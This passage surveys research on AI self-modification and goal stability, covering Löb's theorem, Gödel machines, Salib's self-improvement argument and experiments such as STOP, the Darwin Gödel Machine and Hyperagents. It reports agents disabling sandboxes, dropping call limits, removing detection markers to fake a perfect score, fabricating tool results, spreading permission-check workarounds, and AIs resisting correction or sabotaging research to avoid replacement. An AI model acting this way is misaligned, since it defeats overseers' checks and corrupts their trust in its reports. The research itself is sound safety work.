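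A trust region doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the training program's new probabilities with its old ones. Other corrections weight each token by the ratio of the training program's probability to the inference program's. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the inference program gives it 0.4, the ratio is 0.025, so the token counts for a fortieth as much in the update. But the ratio corrects only the choice of the next token, not the text that led up to it.

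Researchers disagree about whether the main problem is the rounding itself or how training responds to it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a numerical part that stays roughly constant and a part that changes during training. Fixes for the constant part include a more precise number format and low-level code whose results don't depend on how many requests the program handles at once.

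*Beyond Precision* (2026) puts more weight on the changing part, describing the mismatch as a failure of the training process that develops along with the model. It reports that lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) when the model's answers suddenly got longer kept training stable. In the recurrence, better arithmetic reduces ε, while a lower learning rate probably reduces L, because an error in one round then has less effect on the next.

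Engineers rewrote the code that runs a model to make it faster, and the outputs stayed almost the same. That would have been good enough for most users, but the outputs went back into training, where the small differences could grow. This may be the closest existing example of the problem raised in the forum discussion.

### Can anyone contain such feedback?

Developers can filter data and lower learning rates because they notice the problem and can stop the run. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of research projects on AI safety, and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that no such control could work permanently for an AI that no longer needs people, by which they mean machinery that keeps learning and maintains and produces its own parts.

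Their argument, known as *substrate-needs convergence*, is roughly that such a machine can control its effects on the world only by measuring them, comparing them with what it intended, and correcting any difference. But it can measure and model only a small part of what its many components do to their surroundings. Some of the unmonitored effects will help the components responsible survive or multiply, so those components become more common. This selection acts on all physical effects, including those that nobody measures. Over time, it would favour conditions that suit machines, such as temperatures and chemicals that people can't survive. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

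*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* is a summary whose author doesn't take a side. In a discussion of it, several participants agreed that the most important premise is that keeping such a system to its goals would take more control than any system can have. The summary doesn't try to prove it. A reader who asked for the proof was told that following it would take long conversations, which gives others little reason to accept the premise.

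One critic accepted that some errors are inevitable but denied that they must compound. He pointed out that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that they can work well below the limit of their abilities and use the spare resources for backups, so that small errors cancel out. He expected a more intelligent system to be better at this. His point is consistent with the recurrence, in which drift can stay within 0.01 even when every round adds new errors.

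Backups work well for aircraft because aircraft software doesn't keep changing. Suppose a system stores three copies of a program, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of being damaged between two checks. If the system always restores the version that at least two copies share, the chance of losing the program falls to about three in a million. But this works only because the copies are supposed to be identical, and an improved successor isn't supposed to be identical to its predecessor.

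In the same discussion, a defender of the argument also cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight. This happened after two fatal crashes had led to stricter controls, and he blamed small oversights of a kind that the controls did not cover. The case shows that controls can miss things, but not that failures must increase, and Boeing's critics would say that better controls were available.

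Another critic suspected that the proof depended on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. The summary's author denied this, and Landry has estimated that selection would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Such an estimate depends on how fast errors arise and how fast the system corrects them, and neither rate is known for machines that don't exist yet.

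Ellen and Landry in effect assume that L is above 1 for every possible design, at least for some effects that matter to people. The examples with L below 1 show that imperfect control doesn't imply this. But they don't show that L would be below 1 for self-sufficient machinery. We can calculate L for the bank because we assumed a formula for how borrowers respond, and nobody has such a formula for how the world would respond to machines that build and redesign themselves.

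## Can a system approve a successor whose outputs it cannot predict?

If a chess program could list every move a stronger successor would make, it could play those moves itself and would be just as strong. It can find a single move by running the successor's code, but that takes as much computing time as the successor needs, and there are far too many positions to check them all this way. A system therefore can't approve a better successor by checking all its outputs in advance. It can still try to establish that the successor will pursue the same goal, which in chess is to win.

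People already approve programs whose outputs they cannot predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. *Vingean reflection* points out that they did know how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win and do so effectively.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a system similar to oneself, such as a successor, without being able to predict its outputs. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people can't foresee what minds much smarter than their own will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its own future versions. The problem arises even for a program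 that never edits its code. As LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* notes, a chess program that can reason about itself wouldn't think for another minute if it expected to spend that minute trying to lose, yet it can't know beforehand what it will think.

The system may rely only on general statements about the successor. For example, it may use "whatever move it makes, it will have judged that move the most likely to win", but not "it will move the knight". Such statements allow much more change than a proper modification does. The system also still has to prove them or find another good reason to believe them.

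### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary method for acting in the world, which can be quite poor, and a second routine that searches for proofs. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes down axioms, the statements that proofs may start from. They describe how each machine instruction changes the memory, what the initial program is, what is known about the environment, and which events bring rewards or costs.
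2. The designer also defines the utility u that the machine should maximise. A typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life at T: u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].
3. While the first routine acts, the second tries out short programs that generate proofs. Each of them can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it line by line. The only instructions that can alter the proof add axioms, apply valid rules or make similarly safe changes, so no false step can get in.
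4. The search routine looks for a proof that making the proposed rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
5. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the search routine.

The comparison in step 4 counts any better rewrites the program would find later as part of the value of waiting, since an unchanged program goes on searching. Suppose one rewrite would gain 5 units of reward but prevent another that the machine would have found an hour later and that would gain 20. The first rewrite is worse than waiting, so the machine can't prove that it is better. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its utility function.

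A Gödel machine evaluates every change using the designer's original utility function, but it doesn't require its outputs to stay the same. If the dispatcher from the first section had this design and were rewarded only for saving minutes, it would accept a faster planner even if it delivered the pharmacy's parcel last. To protect the parcel's arrival time, the utility function would have to include it. Even the utility function is safe only in a limited sense, since the machine could replace it if doing so scored better under the old function.

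The machine also receives its rewards as inputs. If it could prove that tampering with their source would bring more reward, the tampering would count as an improvement.

The design addresses induced inputs through its axioms about the environment, because a proof of higher utility must account for how the world will respond to the new program. Somebody has to supply those axioms, and they can be fairly weak, for example that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution from a known set, but then less follows from them. A proof that the new dispatcher will save time in real traffic needs assumptions about traffic, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

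Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. He doesn't think this should worry us, since people couldn't do much without a proof either. But engineers and most current self-modifying systems usually rely on tests instead.

### Löb's theorem

A more surprising limit applies when the successor will also act on proofs. It follows from a result the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

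Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, because a computer can encode a proof as a number and check it by calculation. We would like T to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true. For a single statement P, we can write this as "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if T already proves P.

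The argument uses a self-referential sentence L: "if T proves L, then P". Gödel showed how to build such sentences. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. If T proves L, then T can also verify that proof, so T proves "T proves L". Together with L itself, this gives P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
2. By assumption, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves L, then P.
3. Step 2 is exactly what L says, and T can carry out all the reasoning so far. T has therefore proved L.
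4. T can verify this proof too, so it proves "T proves L". With L, this gives P.

If T could prove its own soundness for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same. They call this "tiling" because it repeats like tiles on a floor.

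Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, perhaps on a faster computer. It can't list the successor's actions, so it would like to argue in general terms:

- The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
- If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
- Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

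The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is the soundness of T for statements about safety. By Löb's theorem, if T proved the second line for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe. T would then be inconsistent if it could also prove that some action is unsafe. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

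The agent's builders can use the same three lines because they trust T and don't have to prove its soundness inside T. The agent faces an obstacle because it may believe only what T proves.

A system can avoid the undecidability of program equality by choosing rewrites that are easy to check. It can sometimes avoid the Löbian obstacle in a similar way, by working out in detail what a simple successor will do, but this is much harder when the successor will design its own successor using methods the first system doesn't know. The first system then needs some general reason to think that good reasoning will continue, and the three lines were an attempt to provide one.

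A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty if the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will find later. To prove that the rewrite is useful, the machine may then have to prove that those later proofs will be right.

### Successors with weaker theories

One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its maker's. Let T₀ be a theory strong enough for most practical proofs. T₁ contains T₀ and adds the statement that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because each theory proves the soundness only of weaker theories.

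An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because it can prove the second line of the argument for T₉₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. After 100 successors, the last one uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. A system that changed itself once a minute would reach T₀ in 100 minutes, and a higher starting number would only postpone this. The weaker theories may be adequate for everyday work, so the main drawback is that the system can make only a limited number of changes, even though its hardware and knowledge may still be improving.

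Another option is to put a proof checker outside the part of itself that the system is allowed to change. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues that requiring a proof with each modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system, even in programming languages where the meaning of the code can change while it runs. If the checker is fixed, its builders can establish once that it works, and the system doesn't have to prove this about itself. But the system then can't improve the checker, and it may still need some confidence in its later decisions for other purposes, such as judging whether it would be useful to keep running.

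### Agents that estimate instead of proving

Real agents mostly act on probabilities, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them in the same way. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013 but didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of that kind. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

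An agent can lack this trust even if its goals never change. Suppose someone who can predict an agent's choices perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay.

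Demski and colleagues use *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. One version chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides, this version never gains by modifying itself. The proof is short, but it doesn't cover trust in a successor whose choices the agent doesn't know, because this agent has already planned every response.

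Demski and colleagues consider an agent that chooses one response at a time. For example, a chess program might be able to fix its reply to a certain opening now instead of leaving the choice to a later search. If the best fixed reply gives a 55% chance of winning and the program expects its later search to give 60%, it has no reason to fix the reply. If it expects only 50%, it should fix it. They prove that, under several assumptions, leaving the choice open is always at least as good.

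One of these assumptions is that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best option it could fix now. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and treats the assumption as a serious weakness. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to infinitely many responses was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

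The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent's estimate of a later choice may be too low by up to ε, then no modification can look more than ε better than making no change. The error does not grow in the proof, which is encouraging. For the agent to trust itself fully, though, ε has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all available modifications.

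Nobody has yet turned these results into a design for a practical system. Demski and colleagues would like to combine them with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. But the earliest beliefs of a reasoner that uses this method can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent relies on them.

These theorems also concern an agent that has no reason to change its decision rule, whereas recursive self-improvement needs an agent that can recognise a better one. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his description of the project, Demski treats self-trust as the main missing requirement for avoiding harmful self-modification. That is plausible for an agent that would otherwise remove its own safeguards, but it leaves open how the agent should judge an unfamiliar design.

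### Which agents keep their goals?

Other research assumes that the agent can predict the effects of a change, and examines whether the agent would want to keep its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, compares three ways an agent might evaluate its future.

Suppose an agent's utility is the share of parcels it delivers on time, and it expects to score 0.8. It could rewrite its utility function to score every outcome as 1, and it would then have no reason to deliver anything.

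| Type of agent | How it evaluates the rewrite | Value with the rewrite | Value without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 1 | 0.8 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for its changed behaviour | 0 | 0.8 | Rejects |

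The hedonistic agent gives up its goal deliberately, and the ignorant one may do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent of the realistic type makes only changes that keep its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. It may still replace that function if it would act equally well afterwards. Such an agent also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they left the pharmacy out of the original utility function, the agent has reason to resist their attempt to add it later.

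In 2020, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak studied agents that fall short of perfect rationality in different ways. The harm from self-modification does not grow over time if the agent's model of its environment is somewhat inaccurate, but it can grow exponentially if the agent sometimes fails to choose the best action. This is because a poor choice about self-modification may produce a successor that makes poorer choices. Exponential growth corresponds to L > 1 in the recurrence for drift.

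### Does stable self-improvement need its own solution?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a system needs a special theory of trust to approve its successor. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. He argues that this agent would estimate the value of creating a particular successor as it would any other quantity, and so would give the successor's existence the right weight. In his view, researchers will either solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or be able to leave it to that AI.

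Christiano also thinks the Löbian obstacle gives a misleading picture of trust. People treat their own judgements as they might treat a wise colleague's opinion, as strong evidence that can be outweighed rather than as axioms. If an agent learned that it had given a claim a probability of 49% and that the claim was true, it could change its mind.

One natural reply is that a long series of self-modifications requires far more confidence than ordinary judgement provides. A person whose mind runs as software might want to become much more intelligent without losing their values. If they relied on ordinary judgement through a billion small changes, they would probably either end up with different values or stop because they couldn't be sure enough. Researchers who work on formal proofs hope proofs could provide the missing confidence.

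Christiano answers that "billions" of changes is too high an estimate. Ten improvements of 30% each already make a system almost 14 times as productive, and by then it has far outgrown the methods it started with. The system could save up small changes and install them together once they added up to a 30% improvement. Even if it ran at the old speed until each package was ready, it would lose less than a quarter of its speed by waiting.

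Packaging changes together doesn't remove their individual risks. If a package contains 100,000 changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the package has a 9.5% chance of containing a bad one. Across ten such packages, the chance rises to 63%, the same figure as in the previous section. Christiano expects the failures to be related instead of independent, and he notes that the old version can watch its successor work and listen to its arguments. Larger packages leave more time for such checks. He also thinks the dangerous kind of bug, which changes a system's aims while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, is much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

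His argument depends heavily on its starting assumption. An agent whose estimates are right on average can still go wrong when it picks the most promising of many candidates, because the winner is often the one it overestimated most. If it compares 100 equally good successors and its errors are normally distributed, the one it rates highest will look, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. A well-calibrated agent would allow for this, but that takes more skill than making estimates that are right on average. AI systems may also become good at writing their successors' code before they become good at judging what goals those successors will pursue, which would create a dangerous period before anyone could safely leave the problem to them.

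### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI would see a more capable successor as a threat, for the same reasons people might. The successor could have different goals and would be better at pursuing them.

Copying the training objective into the successor wouldn't solve this problem, because an AI can learn a goal that differs from the one it was trained on. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped the AI open more chests. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

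Salib gives the example of a factory AI whose objective rewards it for making paper clips, and which has learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting the clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the objective, but the first AI cares about bending and will see the successor as a failure. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal in its own opaque weights.

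An AI would have reason to refrain from improving itself only if it recognised this danger before it was able to do so, and if it didn't yet know how to give a successor its own goals. Salib thinks this situation is the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AIs may be better than people at agreeing to hold back, for example by showing one another their code, and that they might even sabotage human research.

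Critics object that an AI could make many improvements that hardly threaten its goals. It could buy faster processors, learn more about the world, build narrow tools, or run temporary copies of itself. It could also proceed in small steps and keep backups. Salib replies that the safer improvements probably bring smaller gains, and that a successor with new goals wouldn't want anyone to restore the old version. He thinks even speed may be risky, because a simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than ours would face different choices from the original and might develop different priorities. The dispatcher shows that extra time can change what a program does, but not that its goals would change.

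A system may also recognise a risk without having a reason to avoid it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the argument and apply it to AIs, but a system whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if its successor has a different goal. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, but this does not test Salib's prediction, because people direct that work and he explicitly excludes systems that people use as tools for improving AI.

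An AI that can't guarantee its successor will share its goals might still approve it. Suppose that, by the AI's own goals, staying as it is has a value of 1, and a successor is worth 3 if it keeps those goals and 0 if it doesn't. The AI should then approve the successor if the chance that it keeps them is above one in three. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he counts this among an AI's reasons for obstructing human research. The prospect of being replaced also weakens the AI's case for staying as it is. If people are about to replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals, staying as it is may be worth only 0.1, and the AI should approve its own successor if the chance is above about 3%.

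## What do present self-modifying AI systems keep fixed?

Present self-modifying systems evaluate a successor by running it on a set of tasks and recording its score. They don't check whether it shares their goals. In the best-known systems, only the *scaffold*, the ordinary code around a language model, can change. The scaffold includes the model's prompts, its tools and the rules for when to call it. The model's weights stay frozen, and the system normally can't modify the tasks or the scoring program.

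Fixing these parts lets researchers compare scores from one version to the next. It doesn't keep the system's behaviour the same, and in some of the experiments a score rose even though the ability it was supposed to measure hadn't improved.

### An early improver

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a working improver that reads its own code. The first version asked GPT-4 for several rewrites of a program and returned the one with the highest score. They then had it rewrite its own code. They scored each candidate improver by running it on a set of test problems and averaging the scores of its solutions, so a new improver didn't have to give the same outputs as the old one.

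One improved version also beat the original on five new kinds of problem. It scored 75% on a well-known logic problem, compared with 21% for the original, but was less than two points better on another task. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, average performance fell over the rounds.

The original improver contained limits on how often it could call the model. Rewrites often left these limits out to simplify the code. When nothing else enforced the limits, programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver tended to select those programs. In a separate trial, GPT-4 rewrote the improver 10,000 times, and 0.42% of the results appeared to switch off the *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. A warning in the code did not detectably change this rate.

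One line of the scoring code also had a fault. It counted the predictions that matched the correct labels and divided by the number of labels. Some rewritten code returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the reported accuracy rose above 1,000%. The scoring used NumPy, which may in that case compare every prediction with every label. With 100 of each, it makes 10,000 comparisons. If half of them match, the reported accuracy is 5,000 divided by 100, or 5,000%, even if the predictions are no better than guesses.

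### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes half its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it replaces proofs with benchmark results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many children already lowers it.
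2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The child joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase.

The only ability step 4 requires the child to keep is editing code, since an agent without it could make no further changes. The child doesn't have to beat its parent or give the same answers. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Keeping such agents seems to have helped, because a version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse.

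After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%, and the score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now old models, and the SWE-bench tests have the flaws described earlier. The comparison between versions is therefore more informative than the scores. When the original agent made all the changes, improvement slowed early, so the better agents were probably also better at rewriting code.

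The new features also helped on a different benchmark and with a different model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

These results are evidence of improvement, but they don't show how much of the old behaviour survived. On 200 tasks, a rise from 20% to 50% means solving 100 tasks instead of 40. In principle, the new agent could have failed all 40 that the old one solved. That is very unlikely, but finding smaller losses requires comparing the two agents task by task.

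In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop Claude from fabricating tool calls. When its input got very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever Claude used a tool. The scoring program counted an error if a marker appeared in Claude's own text, because that meant Claude was imitating a tool call.

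One agent reduced how often the model invented results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two changes, but it had stopped adding the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but without the markers the scoring program could no longer detect them. A rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one over the agent that had made real progress.

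The agents couldn't see or edit the scoring program, and the researchers found that this kind of cheating was more common when they could. But the scoring program relied on a log produced by the agents' code. A system can still cheat a fixed evaluator if it can change the evidence the evaluator uses.

Several later systems vary this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants, while Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Tests run before the task can cover only the version of Live-SWE-agent that starts it.

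### When the procedure for making changes can also change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model follows a fixed set of instructions for studying an agent's failures and proposing the next feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes this procedure editable as well. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's first instruction was simply to modify any part of the codebase.

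| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | What decides acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The language model, test problems and scoring | The highest average score among the candidates |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents and instructions for proposing changes | The code compiles and can still edit other code |
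| Hyperagents | The task agent and the procedure for changing it | The model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | The code compiles |

In both of the later systems, scores affect which agents have children, but not which ones stay in the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version of their system five times and reported medians. One task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. After 100 rounds, the best agents predicted correctly for 71% of the papers in a separate test set. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. An existing AI reviewer designed by people scored 63%, which is within the new agents' confidence interval of 59% to 75%, so it is uncertain whether the new agents are better.

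The editable procedure made a difference, since the median score stayed at zero when the original meta agent made all the changes. The researchers then took meta agents from the successful runs and had them improve a new agent that graded answers to mathematics competition problems. After 50 rounds, the new agent scored 62%, while one improved by the original meta agent still scored zero. When the whole system could modify itself for 200 rounds, it reached 64% with experience from the earlier runs and 61% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The experience clearly made improvement faster, but it may not have raised the final score.

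The system also learned to keep notes for later rounds, and these record how its paper reviewer changed. Version 55 accepted 25% of papers and judged 63% correctly. Version 64 accepted 53% and judged 61% correctly. Their accuracy was almost the same, but they must have disagreed on at least 28 out of 100 papers. Authors would have noticed the difference, since version 55 accepted only 38% of the papers that had actually got in, while version 64 accepted 64%. Version 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Checking accuracy alone would have caught this second change but probably not the first.

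### Do frozen weights limit what a system can do?

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes a self-modifying system as S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold code that can change. It argues that an unchanged W is poor evidence that the system has stabilised. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after further training, so changes the system makes to C between assessments may go unnoticed.

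Their argument starts from a quality score V that can't exceed 1. If the score starts at V₀ and round t raises it by η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

For example, a system that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The same is true for any lower ceiling. They then make two assumptions:

- **M1:** Rewriting C can bring new results within reach even if W stays the same.
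- **M2:** For any given W, there is a highest quality, V*(W), that the system can't exceed with any scaffold the model could build.

If both are true, improvement must level off eventually, but it needn't slow down steadily before that. For instance, an agent might write a script to test its patches in isolation and keep the script for later rounds. It could then find patches it previously couldn't check.

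M1 is plausible because a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication gives exact answers if C sends the numbers to a calculator. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with a frozen model also fit M1 but don't prove it, because the original agent might have solved the same tasks with many more attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which nobody has yet run, to separate the two explanations. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and count the tasks that at least one of many attempts solves.

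M2 may be close to trivial. If no score can exceed 1, a ceiling always exists, but it might be 1 itself. M2 is useful only if V*(W) is well below 1, and there is no known way to calculate V*(W). C could also contain a program that tries millions of solutions, trains a second model or calls a stronger one. W would stay frozen in each case, but the results would depend on much more than W. Experiments can exclude these cases by fixing the model and the budget, but that restriction would be easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues already suggest letting a future Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the script that trains its model.

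A ceiling on quality also doesn't limit how many outputs can change, even though it limits the total improvement. The two paper reviewers had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed about more than a quarter of the papers. A system could switch between such versions forever without improving. This makes the case for checking the scaffold stronger than the original argument did, because relevant outputs can change even after improvement has stopped.

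Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also collected some data, but they say it can't be used to test their hypothesis. Two Claude models tried to fix 55 software bugs, making 1,650 attempts of four rounds each. For the stronger model, the average gain after the first round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But we'd expect some decline anyway, because solved tasks can't improve further and the remaining ones are harder.

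A study of 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company found that the amount of changed code fell over the session in 70% of those with more than one saved set of changes. A similar decline appeared in 9,395 sessions by programmers who worked before AI tools existed. People also tend to make large changes first and polish later, so the decline doesn't show that the AI had reached the limit of what its scaffold allowed.

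The researchers' first scoring program rejected the known correct fix for 23 of 50 bugs, which they discovered only because they tested the program on those fixes. When they compared 30 agents from the same family of models, more than half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 bugs, and at least one bug was not fixed by any of them. Copies of one model that vote on whether to accept a change may likewise share blind spots, although this experiment measured the agents' ability to fix bugs, not to judge other agents' work.

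### Measuring drift from the first answer

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 63 each of programming tasks, school mathematics problems and questions that test truthfulness, then prompted it to improve each answer for up to 20 rounds. The model's weights and code stayed fixed, so it was repeatedly revising its answers rather than modifying itself. The same measurements could still be useful for a system that rewrites its code.

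Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

The first part compares numerical representations of what the two answers mean. The second compares how often they use each word, and the third compares features such as length and lists. The last part measures how far recent answers have moved as a group. The researchers set the weights and threshold using a few examples that people had labelled for drift. A run was supposed to stop if the index exceeded 0.44.

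Comparing each answer with the first is a good choice because it can reveal a slow build-up of small changes. But the index measures how much the text changes. Reformatting a correct explanation is harmless but raises the index, while removing the word "not" from a long safety instruction may hardly affect it. To detect drift in relevant outputs, someone would first have to specify which parts of an answer matter.

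| Tasks | Quality at first | Quality at the end | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The programming and mathematics answers broke none of the explicit rules, such as the requirement to write valid code. The truthfulness answers broke rules 170 times, and 91 of these violations involved made-up information. Rules that a program can easily check therefore seem to have been preserved better than the requirement to be truthful.

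Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards kept drift under control, but their experiment can't show this because they didn't run the process without the safeguards for comparison. If runs stop when they cross the threshold, low average drift is also partly a result of the stopping rule.

Some of the reported figures also contradict each other. In one place, 91.5% of the tasks settle on a stable answer within 20 rounds, and in another only 27.5% do. The calibration set has six tasks in one description and 18 in another. The total of 3,780 rounds implies that all 189 tasks ran for the full 20 rounds, although most supposedly stopped after about eight. Measuring drift from a fixed starting point is still a sound idea, but these results are weak evidence that this index works.

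### How selection spreads a fault

A fault that would do little harm in one answer can become common if the system keeps and reuses it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record. The second completes its task, gets a high score and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. If developers then train a new model on the second agent's work, the model may learn the workaround too.

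They explain this in terms of variation, selection and inheritance. Suppose one in 100 agents uses the trick, and the higher score makes each of them twice as likely to become a parent. If children always inherit it, the ratio of agents with the trick to agents without it doubles every generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 128 to 99 after seven generations, when 56% of agents use the trick. The trick spreads without being rewarded directly because the evaluator counts finished tasks and doesn't check permissions. STOP's improver came to select programs that ignored their limits in much the same way.

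Adding a permission check to the evaluator would stop this trick from spreading, provided the agents can't tamper with the check, but it wouldn't stop faults that nobody had thought to look for. Removing the first agent that used a trick may not help, because its skills, data and descendants may already contain the trick. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend recording where each part of a system came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive partly does this by showing which agent each version came from and what changed.

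Faults can also arise without any trick. An agent might learn that it may skip a confirmation step on a test server, and then store the rule as "skip the confirmation step". The stored rule leaves out the condition that made skipping the step safe.

Some researchers call it *misevolution* when an agent becomes less safe through its own learning. Gong and colleagues cite TAME, a study of this problem in agents' memories, and EAL-Bench, which links unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission. They also discuss research on how further training can make a model better at a task but less reliable at refusing harmful requests. This is a good reason to measure safety separately from ability.

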